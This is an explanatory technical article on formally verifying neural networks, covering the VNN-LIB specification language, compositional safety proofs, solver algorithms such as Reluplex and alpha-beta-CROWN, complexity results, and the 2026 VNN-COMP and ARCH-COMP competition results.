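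Ladner and colleagues describe the movements permitted in MetaRoom as tiny. Such small movements keep the ranges narrow enough for a proof to be feasible. If the limit were 10⁻⁵ metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) in either direction, a robot moving at one metre per second would cover that distance in ten microseconds. Proving the same property along one centimetre of its path would take 500 adjoining regions, even if the camera moved in a straight line. A proof at this scale demonstrates the method but gives little evidence of whether the robot will recognise what it sees as it crosses a room.

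### Languages for stating properties

Most network verifiers read properties in a format called VNN-LIB. As with an SMT solver, the query describes a counterexample. Take the earlier example of two neurons whose outputs should add up to at most 2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. After a line that gives the version, the query in VNN-LIB 2.0 looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
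  (declare-output Z real [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> (+ Z[0] Z[1]) 2.0))
```

The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted slightly different dialects. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output. To state monotonicity, users had to merge two copies of the network into a single file, and the verifier could not easily detect that the halves were identical. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give the format an exact grammar and meaning, which they checked for consistency in the proof assistant Agda. A query can now declare several networks and state that two are the same, or that they have the same structure but different weights, as after quantisation. The verifier can then reuse results from one network when it analyses the other.

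The query includes the word "real" because of the rounding problem that Szász and colleagues exposed. It lets the verifier treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, and makes explicit that the result may not hold for the program that runs. If the user writes "float32" instead, the verifier must account for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Because ONNX still lacks a formal definition, Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB in terms of a separate mathematical account of the network format, which no one has yet supplied for ONNX.

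In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. Some tools still fell back on the old version when the new one contained something they did not recognise.

VNN-LIB is too low-level for people to write comfortably. By Cordeiro and colleagues' count, the one-line definition of robustness becomes a couple of thousand lines in the first version of VNN-LIB for a small image. They argue that verifying networks is largely a problem of programming-language design. Engineers often write one version of a property for training, another for the verifier and a third for the rest of the system, with no guarantee that the three agree. Cordeiro and colleagues want tools to derive all three from a single specification. Two languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, partly achieve this. In both, a user can write "for every image in this dataset" and the tools generate the individual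 queries.

Seshia and Sadigh raised a different difficulty. A better specification language prevents mistakes in properties that people already know how to express, such as the ACAS Xu rules, but it does not help them define a stop sign.

### From a network property to a proof about a system

A property that looks weak by itself can be exactly what a larger proof needs. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, show this with a network that steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the network receives the latest and the previous sensor readings of the car's sideways position, s′ and s, and outputs a change in its sideways velocity. The wind changes by at most 1 per step, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The goal is to prove that the car never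 leaves the road, however long it drives. The proof needs only one fact about the network f:

if |s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25, then |f(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

To see why this is enough, let p and p′ be the car's previous and latest positions. If neither the wind nor the steering changed, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last, and reach 2p′ − p. The network then changes this by f(s′, s), and the wind by some d of at most 1. The next position is

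p″ = 2p′ − p + f(s′, s) + d

According to the property, f(s′, s) is within 1.25 of −2s′ + s. Each reading is the true position plus an error, so the positions cancel. What remains is at most twice the latest sensor error, plus the previous error, the 1.25 and the change in the wind:

|p″| < 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3

The next reading is therefore below 3.25 in size, and the property applies again at the following step. By induction, a car that starts within these limits stays within 3 units of the centre of the road forever. Automatic tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings usually cover a limited number of steps, rarely more than a few hundred.

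The argument has two independent parts. A network verifier proves that the trained network has the property, and people prove in a proof assistant that any function with this property keeps the car on the road. The second part does not depend on the weights, so if someone retrains the network, only the first part has to be proved again. Vehicle connects the two parts by letting a user write the property once. It can then use the property to train the network, pass it to Marabou for verification, and export it to Rocq, Agda or two other proof assistants. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car's safety in all four.

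Their second example is a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the current concentration of the drug in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The property is

current concentration + peak concentration from the new dose ≤ safe limit

The device waits long enough between doses for the concentration from earlier ones to be falling, so the total cannot exceed this sum. Daggitt and colleagues used this to prove, in about 1,200 lines of Rocq, that the concentration stays below the limit after any number of doses. They trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and used Marabou to prove the property for it. The proof relies on a simple model of the body as a single compartment, and the network property covers only adults aged 18 to 89 whose measurements lie in set ranges. The theorem also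 requires no minimum dose, so a device that never gave any antibiotic would satisfy it.

Both examples use measurements that are already numbers. In this kind of proof, Cordeiro and colleagues also include a step that relates the network's vectors to the quantities in the rest of the system. For the car, this step may be only a change of units. For a network that steers by camera, it would require a mathematical description of how roads and pedestrians turn into pixels, which brings back the original problem of specification.

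The proof assistant accepts the network property as an axiom or an assumption without checking it, so Vehicle and Marabou become part of the trusted computing base. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can at least check that the network file has not changed since Marabou verified it. Rounding errors when the network runs are a further risk, because the specification is about real numbers. The bound for the car leaves no room for these errors, since the four terms already add up to 3. An engineer could prove the network property with 1.24 in place of 1.25, which would leave 0.01 for rounding.

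## How a solver proves a property of a trained network

Marabou, which proved the network properties for the car and the dosing device, searches for a counterexample. Like most network verifiers, it turns the claim that no input in this set breaks the property into a list of constraints and checks whether they have a solution. As with any SMT query, a solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property is proved.

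The two neurons from the earlier examples are enough to show the main methods. Each input now lies between −1 and 1, and the output is the sum of the two neurons:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5. It is true, since the largest possible value of y is 2.

### From a property to constraints

Let a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and let p and q be the results of applying ReLU to them. A counterexample would have to satisfy all of these constraints:

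- −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂
- p = ReLU(a) and q = ReLU(b)
- p + q > 2.5

Without the third line, this would be a linear program, a problem in which every constraint is linear. Solvers can handle linear programs with many thousands of variables. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes on the theory, writes each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases:

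(a ≤ 0 and p = 0) or (a > 0 and p = a)

The neuron is off in the first case and on in the second. With two neurons there are four combinations, each of which is a linear program:

| First neuron | Second neuron | y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

None of them allows y to exceed 2.5, which proves the property. But every additional neuron doubles the number of combinations. The clothing classifier has 1,024 ReLUs, so it has up to 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, a number with 309 digits. Many of these can't occur for any input in a given set, but a practical verifier must still rule out large groups at once.

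### Bounding the output

Interval arithmetic does this with the least computation. Both a and b lie between −2 and 2, so p and q lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The sum a can be 2 only if x₂ is 1, and b can be 2 only if x₂ is −1, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for both sums depending on the same x₂.

Linear bounds do. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its two end points:

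ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For l = −2 and u = 2, the right side is (z + 2)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which lowers the bound from 4 to 3. An incomplete verifier that used only these bounds would have to return "unknown", because 3 is still more than 2.5.

Zonotopes, which VeryDiff uses to compare two networks, give the same result here. Let x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, where each e is an unknown between −1 and 1. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) always lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, so the verifier can replace it with z/2 + ½ + ½e, using a new unknown e for each neuron. Adding the two neurons gives

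y = e₁ + 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₄

which is again at most 3.

A star set is like a zonotope but can also include linear constraints on the unknowns, such as e₁ + e₂ ≥ 0. This lets the verifier cut the set of inputs exactly where a neuron turns on. In the example, cutting the square of inputs along x₁ + x₂ = 0 leaves two triangles, which zonotopes can't represent because they are always symmetric about their centres. With star sets, the verifier can follow each triangle through the network without approximation, but it has to solve linear programs and keep track of more and more pieces.

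### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound combines case splits with bounds that are quick to compute. The verifier first tries to prove the property with bounds alone. If this fails, it picks an undecided neuron and computes new bounds separately for the on and off cases. It splits a case further only if the bounds in that case are still too loose to prove the property.

| Case | Bound on y | Result |
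|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | Undecided |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 2 | Proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 3 | Undecided |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | Proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ ≤ 2 | Proved |

Three final cases now cover every input, instead of four. The reduction is small here, but a verifier that closes a case with 20 neurons still undecided handles more than a million combinations at once. If the verifier has to keep splitting, it eventually reaches cases in which every neuron is decided. A linear program can settle each of these exactly, which makes the method complete.

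A verifier can also split the range of an input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this approach for networks that control machines. In the example, if x₁ is at most 0, both sums are at most 1, so y is at most 2. If x₁ is at least 0, the linear bound is 8/3, or about 2.67. Splitting this half at x₂ = 0 lowers the bound to exactly 2.5 in both quarters, which is just enough. Splitting inputs works well for a controller with a handful of them. For a picture with 784 pixels, halving every pixel's range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, so splitting on neurons is usually better.

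### Reluplex

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an SMT solver designed for ReLUs that could handle much larger networks. This work later led to Marabou.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that starts from a wrong assignment of values and repairs one violation at a time. Reluplex treats a neuron's sum and its output as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. Suppose the question is whether y can reach 1.5 in the example. In simplified form, the search goes like this:

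1. Every variable starts at 0, so y is too small. The solver sets y and p to 1.5.
2. Now p is 1.5 but ReLU(a) is 0. The solver repairs this by setting a to 1.5.
3. Now a no longer equals x₁ + x₂. The solver sets x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0.5.
4. This makes b equal to 0.5, so q must be 0.5, and y becomes 2.

Every constraint now holds, and the solver has found an answer without splitting on any neuron. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it several times (five in the experiments). It also tightens the bounds on variables as it goes, which often shows that a neuron must be on or must be off.

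Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. They first compared it with other solvers on eight simple problems, all of which had a solution, with a four-hour limit for each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Of the four general SMT solvers, two solved two problems each and the other two solved none. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' results to their exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLUs. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could in principle make its answers wrong.

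Reluplex then checked properties that matter for the system. It proved Property 3, about an aircraft straight ahead, for all 42 networks it applies to, averaging about 11 minutes per network. For another property, it found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

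### Mixed-integer programming

Another approach gives each neuron a switch d, which must be 0 or 1, and leaves the search to a general optimiser. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe the encoding. For the first neuron in the example, it is

a = p − s, with 0 ≤ p ≤ 2(1 − d) and 0 ≤ s ≤ 2d

If d is 0, s must be 0 and p = a, so the neuron is on. If d is 1, p must be 0 and a = −s, so the neuron is off. A problem that mixes 0/1 variables like d with continuous variables is a mixed-integer program.

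Optimisers solve these programs with branch and bound too. They first let d take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. Adding the upper limits on p and s then gives p + s ≤ 2. Since s = p − a, this means that

p ≤ (a + 2)/2

This is the same line as before. The switch therefore adds nothing until the optimiser branches on it.

The number 2 in the encoding comes from the interval bounds on a. Any larger number would also be correct, but using 10 for both neurons would loosen the first bound on y from 3 to 11. Tight bounds are therefore useful even to an exact solver. If the specification sets no limits on the inputs, a suitable number may not exist.

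### What α and β adjust

The verifier α,β-CROWN takes its name from two sets of numbers that it tunes to tighten its bounds. The α values concern the line below ReLU. The line above it is fixed by the end points, but for any α between 0 and 1,

ReLU(z) ≥ αz

A verifier needs a lower line whenever a later weight is negative or the property concerns an output's smallest value. Suppose z lies between −2 and 2, and the verifier must prove that ReLU(z) − z/2 is at least −0.5. Replacing ReLU(z) with αz gives the lower bound (α − ½)z. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound's smallest value is −1, which is too low to prove the property. With α = ½, it is 0, which is the true minimum.

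The best slope depends on the rest of the network, so each undecided neuron gets its own slope α. *Fast and Complete* (2020) tunes such bounds with gradients, much as training tunes weights. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the proof stays sound whenever the verifier stops tuning.

Tuning can also improve the limits l and u for neurons in later layers, which are calculated from bounds on earlier layers. A typical verifier based on linear programs calculates these limits first and then keeps them fixed. The α-CROWN method can tune them together with the bound on the final output, which can make it more powerful than such a verifier, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021).

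The β values take account of case splits. Suppose the output of the example network were y + x₁. When both neurons are off, y is 0 and the output is just x₁, so a bound that ignores the split is 1. But both neurons are off only if x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Subtracting a multiple of a quantity that is never positive can't lower the result, so for any β₁ and β₂ that are not negative,

x₁ ≤ x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

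Setting β₁ = β₂ = ½ makes the right side 0, which lowers the bound from 1 to the true value. β₁ and β₂ are called Lagrange multipliers. The verifier tunes them with gradients too, and again any permitted choice gives a valid bound.

With this method, the solver does not have to solve a linear program for every case. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) reports that branch and bound was up to 1,000 times as fast with this method as with linear programs.

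Much of the speed comes from GPUs. All the cases use the same weights and differ only in their limits and their α and β values, so the verifier can stack them in one array and bound them together. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how this turns thousands of cases into batches of matrix multiplications, the operation GPUs do best. When the verifier splits the input box, it can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. A conventional linear-programming solver benefits much less from a GPU because it works through a chain of dependent steps for each case.

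The current version combines several of the methods above. Ladner and colleagues report that it also adds cutting planes, extra linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of values without a split. For smaller networks, it can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer optimiser.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Before any split, the straight-line approximation cannot give a better bound than 3 in the example, even with a perfect optimiser. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both sums are 1 and the real values of p and q are also 1, but the approximation allows p and q to be 1.5 each.

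In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) investigated how much this matters in practice. They showed that all the linear-relaxation verifiers they knew of fit into one framework. They then used more than 22 years of processor time to find the best bounds possible within that framework for ReLU networks that classify digits and small photographs.

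The smallest input change that alters a classifier's decision lies somewhere between the distance a verifier can prove safe and the smallest successful change an attack can find. The best possible bounds in the framework did little to close this gap, whether or not the networks had been trained to be robust. Solving the same relaxed problem faster or more carefully would therefore not have helped much.

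Salman and colleagues present this as experimental evidence about one class of methods. Branch and bound can get past the barrier because each split allows tighter approximations, and so can cutting planes that link several neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) shows that even a method that approximates one neuron at a time can do so, by considering the neuron's separate inputs instead of only their sum.

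In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 + x₂. Since 1 + x₂ is never negative, it follows that

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂

Similarly, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2, which proves the property without any splits. A neuron with many inputs has a huge number of such inequalities, so a verifier has to select the useful ones.

### How hard the problem can be

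Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete when the arithmetic is exact and the property is made of linear inequalities. Katz and colleagues announced this result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later found and repaired flaws in the proof.

The proof that the problem is hard turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of this kind asks for a choice of true or false for each of several variables that satisfies a list of clauses, such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃". Writing true as 1 and false as 0, a network can evaluate this clause as

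1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

For each clause, the network computes a value that is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if any of them is 1. If the clause contains "not X₁", the network uses 1 − x₁ in place of x₁. It then adds up the values for all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the inputs satisfy them all.

The inputs also have to be exactly 0 or 1, since a verifier could otherwise choose values in between. Bollig's version enforces this with an extra output for each input x:

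ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½

which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues used a different test, meant to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but it also accepts ½.

So a verifier that was fast on every network could solve every such puzzle quickly, and therefore every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do this.

The other half of the proof must show that a correct answer is quick to check. Katz and colleagues proposed checking a counterexample by running the network on it, but they did not rule out that every counterexample needs an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of which neurons are on and off. Once the pattern is known, only a linear program remains, and if it has any solution, it has one of moderate length. This also shows that the problem is easy, in theory, when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed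 limit. It remains NP-hard, however, for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

Deciding whether a property holds is coNP-complete. A false property always has a counterexample short enough to check quickly, but a true one may have no short proof, so storing a record of the proof may take a lot of space.

Other kinds of network can be harder still. Bollig shows that for networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh, a general specification logic leads to a problem Alfred Tarski posed about the exponential function, and nobody knows whether any algorithm can solve it. Some questions about recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. One is whether a given network accepts any sequence.

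In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) obtained a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They asked whether a transformer encoder, which reads a whole sequence and can classify it, accepts at least one input. The question is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists commonly study. It is decidable for encoders that calculate with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, but in some of these cases it is NEXPTIME-hard. No algorithm can solve those cases in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

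The undecidability result does not apply to a model with a limited vocabulary and a maximum input length, because a program could in principle try every possible text. However, this is no more practical than testing the clothing classifier on every picture.

### Networks that people actually train

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, such as those that encode logic puzzles. A trained network may be much easier to verify. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ in the example may each differ by at most 0.2 from the point (0.8, 0.1). Then x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5 and x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.3, so both neurons are on, y is 2x₁, and the solver needs no splits. In robustness questions about small regions, many neurons are often fixed as on or off in this way.

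A smaller margin makes a property harder to prove, too. Linear bounds are enough to prove that y is at most 3, but proving that y is at most 2.5 required two splits with the same bounds. Developers can also train a network to have tighter bounds.

Each network in the ACAS Xu experiments has 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. To prove the property about an aircraft straight ahead, Reluplex needed only 52,080 splits across all 42 networks, an average of 1,240 each. Katz and colleagues found that once the solver had split on about 10% of the neurons, tighter bounds often settled the rest.

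But a network's shape alone does not guarantee that verification will be easy. Sälzer and Lange point out that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions under which the problem is NP-hard. Reluplex also ran out of time on some ACAS Xu questions, including one about a single network over a large range of inputs. When Katz and colleagues tried to prove robustness around every input instead of one known input, they succeeded only on small networks. That proof involves two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are not confined to a small region where most ReLUs could be fixed as active or inactive in advance.

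## What network verifiers prove in competition

Complexity theory shows that some networks are hard to verify, but not how verifiers will perform on the networks people give them. To measure this, researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year since 2020. Thirteen tools took part in 2026.

### Rules and scoring

A benchmark in the competition is a set of related instances, each with a network in ONNX format, a property in VNN-LIB and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues, who organised the 2026 competition, ran all the tools on rented Amazon servers of equal cost. Teams could choose a server with 64 processors and no GPU, or one of two servers with a GPU. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. For example, the 186 ACAS Xu instances each had a limit of 116 seconds.

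A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer costs 150. Time-outs and "unknown" score nothing. If a tool is right with probability p, answering pays on average only when

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must exceed 15/16, or about 94%.

The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. This gives every benchmark the same weight, so one instance was worth 8.3 points in a benchmark with 12 instances and less than 0.1 in safeNLP, which has 1,080.

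The organisers check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. They have no such check for a claimed proof, and count it as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

### The 2026 results

The main part of the competition, the regular track, had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. These are the results of the top four tools and of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier:

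| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total | Share of instances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 93.8% | 2,344.0 |
| vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92.1% | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79.4% | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78.2% | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46.0% | 665.3 |

SuperSimple runs a standard attack to look for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so a basic tool falls behind the best one mostly in proofs.

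The published tables are inconsistent about which benchmarks belong to the regular track. One overview lists seven benchmarks, with 604 instances, in the smaller extended track, but the table of instance counts and the results both list them in the regular track. They must belong to the regular track, because without them it would have only 2,769 instances, fewer than α,β-CROWN settled.

In the extended track, α,β-CROWN settled all 245 instances. On that track's adaptive cruise control benchmark, which has 50 instances, the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs, and vibecheck and PyRAT with 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 proofs and 17 counterexamples add up to 51, at least one instance must count as both proved and refuted. The rules allow this when a counterexample breaks the property only within a rounding tolerance of 0.0001. Such a counterexample earns full points but can't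 be used to penalise a tool that claims a proof.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. It combines established methods, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and linear bounds with tuned slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers describe as "maybe new". It settled only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, which combines years of published research, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Bak had already developed another verifier, nnenum, and many of the benchmarks were public from earlier years. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent with expert direction and plenty of test cases can turn published methods into a competitive verifier.

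In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, using the same points for right and wrong answers as in 2026. α,β-CROWN won that year too, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. NeuralSAT fell to fourth in 2026, although both reports list the same version of its code. The change in benchmarks makes it hard to tell how much verifiers have improved, and Ladner and colleagues suggest scoring some benchmarks specifically to track progress between years.

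### Why parameter counts mislead

The regular track included networks with a few hundred parameters and one with 138 million. The results of α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks show how little size alone explains:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
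| ViT (photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Small regions are easier to verify because they leave fewer ReLUs undecided, but the number of inputs that can change also affects how many are undecided. Suppose a neuron in the first layer has 784 weights, each of size 0.05, and its sum for the original picture is 0.2. If one pixel may change by 0.01, the sum changes by at most 0.0005, so the neuron stays on. If all 784 pixels may change by 0.01 in the same network, the sum can change by up to 0.392, so the neuron may switch off.

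The Relusplitter benchmark makes verification harder without changing what a network computes. It rewrites networks from earlier competitions so that more of their neurons are undecided. One way to do this starts with a neuron whose sum z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always on, so its output is z, which also equals

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

Each new neuron can be on or off. If a verifier approximates each with a straight line, its best upper bound is z + ½ instead of z. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 instances in this benchmark, but SuperSimple settled only 52.

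VGGNet16 is an older image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its instances allow changes to anything from a single pixel to every number in the picture. When only one pixel can change, most of the network's neurons may be fixed as on or off despite its size. The 18 proofs therefore don't show that verifiers can handle every question about a network this large.

The vision transformers in the ViT benchmark are about 2,000 times smaller, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances unsettled. In this benchmark, every colour value in a picture may change by 1/255, or one level. Transformers also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and these products are difficult to bound. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x × x lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic that treats the two factors separately gives −1 to 1.

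To make verification feasible, the proposers used only two or three layers and replaced one of a transformer's standard operations with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60% of test pictures correctly. The proposers also removed pictures for which a basic method could prove robustness or an attack could find a counterexample. The share of instances that a tool proves therefore doesn't show how often it would succeed on ordinary pictures.

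Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 of these instances. These claims count under the rules because no other tool found a counterexample. But pictures with known counterexamples were removed, which leaves few chances to expose a false claim, so ACT's claims are weaker evidence than proofs that someone has checked.

### Certified training

Developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. In certified training, the loss includes a bound on the network's worst behaviour near each training example, which favours weights that give both correct answers and tight bounds.

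Suppose a classifier chooses between boot and bag, and scores boot ahead of bag by m on a picture of a boot. A common measure of error is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls as the lead grows. An attack finds a nearby picture where the lead is only 0.8, for an error of 0.37. Interval arithmetic can prove only that the lead on nearby pictures never falls below −0.5, for an error of 0.97. Training on the attack error alone may leave the network hard to verify, while training on the interval error alone tends to make it less accurate. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the two, which is 0.43 here if the interval error has a weight of 0.1.

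Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time-outs |
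|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A change of 8/255 is eight levels out of 255 for each colour value, which people often barely notice. The normal CIFAR-10 network for changes of this size misclassifies 43% of unchanged pictures. Networks trained without regard to robustness routinely misclassify fewer than 5%, so the guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy.

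The time-outs also make some of these networks hard to compare. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one. But if every image that timed out were correctly classified and robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the normal one 72.62%. The wide network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify.

Of the 60,000 attempts on the six networks, 2,994 timed out, and these alone took about 35 days of running time. Kaulen selected 60 instances of mixed difficulty from these attempts for a competition benchmark, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, and vibecheck 33.

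### From benchmarks to real use

A competition compares tools fairly by running them on the same questions and servers. It can also show progress on a fixed set of questions. Reluplex timed out on some ACAS Xu questions in 2017, whereas three tools settled all 186 instances in 2026. But the results depend on who picks the questions, and a benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, with 1,006 instances. On one of these seven, about the stability of a flying robot, only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved anything.

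Teams can also choose settings for each benchmark in advance. An engineer with a new network would have to find suitable settings first, and might get worse results. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no such tuning, and Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to reduce it.

One benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, uses networks with at most 262,000 parameters to predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. Seven tools settled all 62 instances, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples, so current verifiers can evidently handle questions like these. Whether the 17 violations would matter in flight depends on whether the sensor readings in those counterexamples occur in practice and what the maintenance crew does with the prediction.

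### Networks that control machines

Another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for feedback loops in which a neural network controls a machine. Its 2026 edition tested four tools on 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Each benchmark combines a neural network with equations for the machine and a set of possible starting states. The tools calculate a region that contains every state the machine could reach from those starting states.

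In one benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the following car. All four tools proved that the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds, whatever its starting position and speed within the given ranges.

The collision avoidance benchmark, VerticalCAS, starts with an aircraft descending towards another one 129 to 133 feet below. Once a second, networks advise the pilot how to climb or descend, and the vertical distance must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The pilot may choose among several accelerations that follow the advice. When the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, the tools proved that this requirement was met for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, but found violations at 25.5 and 28.5.

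A violation can occur when the networks give the best possible advice. At 28.5 feet per second and a starting distance of 133 feet, even the strongest acceleration the benchmark allows, a third of gravity, would be too weak to satisfy the property. The distance would be about 110 feet after one second and 97.5 feet after two.

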